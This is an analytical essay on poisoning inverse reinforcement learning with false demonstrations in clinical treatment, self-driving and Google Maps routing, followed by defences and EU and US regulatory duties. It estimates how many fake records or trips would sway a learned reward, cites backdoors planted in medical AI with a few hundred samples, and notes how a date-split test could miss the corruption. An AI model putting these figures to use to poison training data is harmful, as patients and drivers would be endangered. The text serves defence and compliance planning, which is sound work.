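According to a March 2026 paper, *Participatory-informed preference optimization (PiPrO)*, clinical IRL assumes that clinicians act almost optimally on one coherent reward, and it needs records that cover enough of their decisions. Honest clinicians often break the first assumption. For example, two clinicians may have good reasons to disagree about how soon to try a patient without the ventilator.

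Many of the reasons for doctors' treatment choices are missing from the dataset. *Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare* (2024) describes each sepsis patient by 48 indicators in four-hour windows over the first 72 hours, so each case has at most 18 steps. Suppose that, among patients with identical indicators, one doctor gives a high vasopressor dose to 20% and another to 50%. The second doctor may be dishonest, or may treat the patients who arrive with complications that staff record only in free text. If the second explanation is right, taking the median over doctors would discard the only evidence about those patients, and the policy might learn to undertreat them. In driving, by contrast, a reviewer can often watch the video and see why the driver braked.

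The windows can also make cause and effect hard to tell apart. If a nurse records a dose ten minutes late, the dose can fall into the next window and appear to follow a change in blood pressure that it caused. A deliberately altered time would look the same in the data. Filling gaps with fitted curves makes the problem worse, because a curve can smooth a false measurement into the values around it. A hospital should therefore screen the raw measurements before anyone interpolates them.

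It is also hard to say who the contributor is. An average test admission in the ventilation study lasted about a week, or roughly 15 twelve-hour shifts, so each trajectory combines the decisions of many people. To limit one clinician's influence, the hospital would have to attribute each decision to a person, and a junior doctor may be carrying out a consultant's plan.

The developer also cannot resolve this by trying the policy on patients. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) points out that learning from past records, with no safe way to explore new actions, makes the policy highly dependent on the reward. The lack of safe testing also rules out methods such as CUPID, which trace harm back from test runs. A simulator fitted to the same records is a weak substitute because it would reproduce any false relationship between treatment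 and outcome in those records.

Clinical notes might supply some of the missing reasons. But anyone who can edit the notes can add a false one, so the notes need the same protection as the recorded doses.

### What recent work on poisoned medical data adds

A January 2026 analysis, *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, cites studies in which 100 to 500 false samples were enough to plant a backdoor in medical AI, whatever the size of the dataset. In its hypothetical opening example, an insider adds 250 false images to a million, and a system then misses early lung cancers in particular demographic groups. The example is meant to show how such errors could be mistaken for familiar inequalities in care and go unnoticed for years.

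The systems in that analysis include image classifiers and language models, and the numbers do not apply directly to IRL. If the reward has seven fixed terms, 250 false records in a million could move the feature averages by at most 0.025% of the similarity bound κ. As with the delivery vehicle, only a neural-network reward could respond to a hidden mark.

A given number of false records makes up a larger share of a small dataset. If 100 of the 566 training admissions in the ventilation study were false, ρ would be about 18%, well above the 10% that did severe damage in Alipanah's grid worlds.

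### Defences that a hospital could use

Treating each hospital as one contributor solves part of the attribution problem. With five hospitals, a median or a unanimous vote can withstand false records from two of them, but neither method works with a single-centre database such as MIMIC-III. Hospitals also treat different patients, so their policies would differ even if all their records were accurate, and the developer would have to compare the policies on similar cases.

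A developer can build a trusted set by having independent clinicians review the original charts and record whether they would have made the same decision. Clinicians can also answer written cases or treat simulated patients, which lets the developer include dangerous situations without endangering anyone, although people may decide differently when no real patient is involved. The set should include patients who died. The ventilation study excluded unsuccessful discharges for sensible reasons, but this removed many of the cases that show which decisions are most dangerous.

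The most useful protection may be a fixed clinical limit. The guidelines behind the ventilation study permit removal of the breathing tube only if, among other conditions, the patient takes no more than 30 breaths a minute and has an oxygen saturation of at least 88%. In the study, the oxygen conditions affected the policy through a penalty with a weight of 0.08, which false records could reduce further. If the same conditions were a rule outside the reward, they would block a recommendation that violated them, whatever the weight. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning would lose this advantage because it infers safety limits from the records, so someone who could distort the reward might also loosen the limits.

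A clinician would normally have to approve each recommendation, and the four hours between decisions leave time to consider it. This review is more likely to catch a strange recommendation than a slight bias towards higher doses, which each clinician might accept as reasonable. The accepted doses would then enter the records as new demonstrations, so the hospital should mark every decision that followed a recommendation and exclude it from later training.

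### IRL on real roads

IRL is closer to real-world use in driving than in medicine. *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues, 2022) describes DriveIRL, a planner built at the self-driving company Motional. The planner proposes a varied set of trajectories, removes unsafe ones with a simple filter, and scores the rest with a model trained by maximum-entropy IRL on more than 500 hours of expert driving in Las Vegas. The researchers then tested it in heavy traffic on the Las Vegas Strip, where the car dealt with vehicles cutting in and braking abruptly. These road trials do not show that Motional adopted the planner for commercial service.

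Because the filter acts first, even a badly wrong reward can select only trajectories that pass it, though perhaps the most aggressive of them.

The largest published use of IRL is in route planning. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes a reward trained on about 110 million trips by people using the app's navigation mode. The researchers removed trips with loops, poor GPS or unusual length. Their algorithm calculates probabilities for a traveller's next few choices, as maximum-entropy IRL does, then assumes they take the best route from there. The suggested driving route exactly matched the one people took in 49.6% of cases worldwide, compared with 42.8% for the earlier hand-tuned model.

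Barnes (2023) reports in *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps* that the reward also improved routes in live experiments with users. IRL therefore influenced the directions real drivers received, at least in those tests. The 2023 publications do not establish whether it still does.

### How a few trips could change one street

The Google model has about 360 million parameters, nearly all of them adjustments to individual road segments. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because it had a gate, so the app sent drivers on a long detour. The gate is almost never closed, and people kept using the road. IRL learned from their trips to cancel the road's penalty. In Spokane, it learned to put a heavy penalty on a road that the map wrongly showed as open.

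False trips could exploit the same mechanism to make a private road look open. A driving trip covers about 100 segments, so 110 million trips give roughly 30 passes per parameter, with far fewer on a quiet street than on a motorway. Thirty false trips along an average street would make up half of the evidence about it, while ρ for the whole dataset would be about one in 3.7 million. These figures only estimate exposure, since the researchers did not test manipulated trips. The researchers also prevented any segment from having a positive reward, so false trips could at most raise a road's reward to zero, which would not make the road worth a detour for its own sake.

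The standard accuracy test might not reveal the problem. The researchers split two weeks of trips by date, training on one part and evaluating on the other. If someone supplied false trips throughout the two weeks, both parts would contain them, and the corrupted reward would seem to predict real behaviour well.

People have fed false movements to Google Maps, although this affected live traffic reports and not an inferred reward. In 2020, Android Authority reported that the artist Simon Weckert had pulled a wagon of 99 phones through Berlin, each with its own SIM card and navigating in the app, which made the map show a traffic jam on an empty street. The wagon had to keep moving, and the jam disappeared if a single vehicle passed at normal speed. Android Authority later reported that others had repeated the trick, in one case with as few as 20 phones.

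Although separate accounts did not stop Weckert, one honest driver did, so his success depended on choosing a street where he supplied nearly all the data. A false jam makes a street look less attractive, but the same data would probably have raised the street's inferred reward. Ninety-nine trips down a street, if they passed the filters, would suggest that many people prefer it, and the preference would seem stronger if they appeared to choose it despite slow traffic.

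A routing company could count each person once per street and require trips from several independent people before it reverses a closure. The trips in Google's dataset were de-identified, so a company that does the same would have to apply these limits first. It should also inspect the segments where the learned reward differs most from the map. Barnes describes this comparison as a way to find better routes, but a reviewer could also use it to look for manipulation, and check with the landowner or local authority before the company sends traffic through a gate.

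### Comparing the two fields

| | Treatment recommendations | Self-driving cars | Route planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributors | Known staff, but many per patient | Hired drivers whom the company can identify | Millions of app users |
| New demonstrations on request | Written cases and simulated patients | Yes, on a closed course if necessary | Possible, but not for every street |
| Simulation | Depends largely on the same records | Good for motion, weaker for human reactions | Routes are easy to compute, their dangers less so |
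| Dangerous cases | Common, but with missing causes | Rare, so the company must stage them | Trip data seldom show why a road is unsafe |
| Time to intervene | Usually minutes or hours | Often less than a second | The driver can ignore the route |

A self-driving company can use nearly every defence described so far, but its cars have so little time to react that they need an automatic safety filter. A routing company should concentrate on counting how many independent people provide demonstrations for each street. A hospital should rely most on protected records, reviewed cases and fixed clinical limits, and least on automatic screening.

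### EU duties and when they begin

Two articles of the EU's AI Act are directly relevant to manipulated demonstrations. Article 10 requires developers of high-risk systems to manage their training data, including its origin and preparation, and to use data that is relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible. Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks that manipulate training data or pretrained components.

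Neither duty applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as employment and biometrics, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety law. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*.

Medical AI falls under the later date if the device needs assessment by an outside body, as software that recommends treatment generally does. Team-NB, the association of the bodies that carry out these assessments, confirms that the AI Act's requirements will apply directly to medical devices. This could change under a December 2025 proposal, described in Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* (2026), that would make device law the main framework instead. Until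 August 2028, the binding duties come from existing device law, which already requires risk management, clinical evidence and information security.

Under the amended Article 2, by contrast, only a few provisions of the AI Act apply directly to cars and other products under the vehicle-approval laws, and Articles 10 and 15 are not among them. The European Parliament and Council expect those laws to adopt corresponding requirements "in due course". ERTICO lists August 2028 as the date for vehicle safety components, but that is not the date on which Article 15 itself starts to apply. EU vehicle approval already requires a cybersecurity management system under UN Regulation No. 155.

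A small delivery vehicle that uses pavements may count as machinery. The amendment also moved machinery out of the AI Act's direct requirements, and it obliges the European Commission to write equivalent requirements into machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. Route planning for convenience alone does not count as a safety component unless a failure would endanger people.

Products on the market before the relevant date are largely exempt from the new duties until their design changes significantly. A developer who later infers a new reward from new recordings would have to judge whether that counts as a significant design change.

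Even when Article 15 applies, it will not specify what value of ρ a developer's system must withstand. Its general wording refers to "unauthorised third parties", which clearly covers a thief who edits files but less clearly covers a hired driver who submits bad runs. Its specific reference to data poisoning has no such restriction, so a cautious developer would prepare for both kinds of attacker. Technical standards should eventually make the duty more precise, but their delay was one reason for the postponement.

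### US rules for devices and vehicles

In the United States, a medical developer first has to establish whether its product is legally a device. The law excludes some software whose recommendations a clinician can independently check. For connected devices that need review before sale, section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act requires a plan for handling security vulnerabilities, processes that give reasonable assurance of cybersecurity, and a list of software components. Manufacturers must also follow the quality-management rules of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). None of these binding requirements specifically mentions false demonstrations. Draft guidance that the FDA published in January 2025 lists data poisoning as a threat to AI devices, but such guidance is not binding.

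Federal law largely relies on manufacturers to certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, rather than requiring approval before sale. Manufacturers must recall vehicles with a defect that poses an unreasonable safety risk. A standing order from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), first issued in 2021 and amended in 2025, requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving. The agency's 2022 cybersecurity best practices are voluntary. States add their own rules, such as California's permit requirement for driverless cars.

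A developer could support its case under each rule as follows. The evidence is a suggestion, and no regulator has promised to accept it.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Evidence a developer could offer |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 10, for medical devices | Binding from 2 August 2028 | Origin of every record, reasons for exclusions, number of independent contributors for each dangerous situation |
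| AI Act, Article 15, for medical devices | Binding from 2 August 2028 | Threat model with a stated ρ, results of planted attacks, rewards refitted without each hospital |
| EU medical-device law | Binding | Clinical evaluation, independent review of charts, fixed treatment limits |
| EU vehicle approval and UN Regulation No. 155 | Binding | Controls on data suppliers, protected recordings, tests of the safety filter |
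| AI requirements under EU machinery law | To apply by 2 August 2028 | The same threat model and attack tests, with staged hazards |
| US device cybersecurity and quality rules | Binding where they cover the product | Signed data history, plan for replacing a corrupted reward, software inventory |
| FDA draft guidance on AI devices | Not binding | Specific tests for data poisoning |
| US vehicle defect and crash-reporting rules | Binding | Incident logs, hazard tests, ability to stop and repair the fleet |
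| NHTSA cybersecurity best practices | Voluntary | Security reviews of suppliers and update systems |

The documents for Article 10 and Article 15 should refer to the same dataset. Otherwise, a hospital might show that its own records are complete and representative but test its defences on a cleaner public database, which would be weak evidence of how well they protect its own data. Given the results of the ventilation study, agreement with past clinicians should also count as weak evidence in either set of documents.
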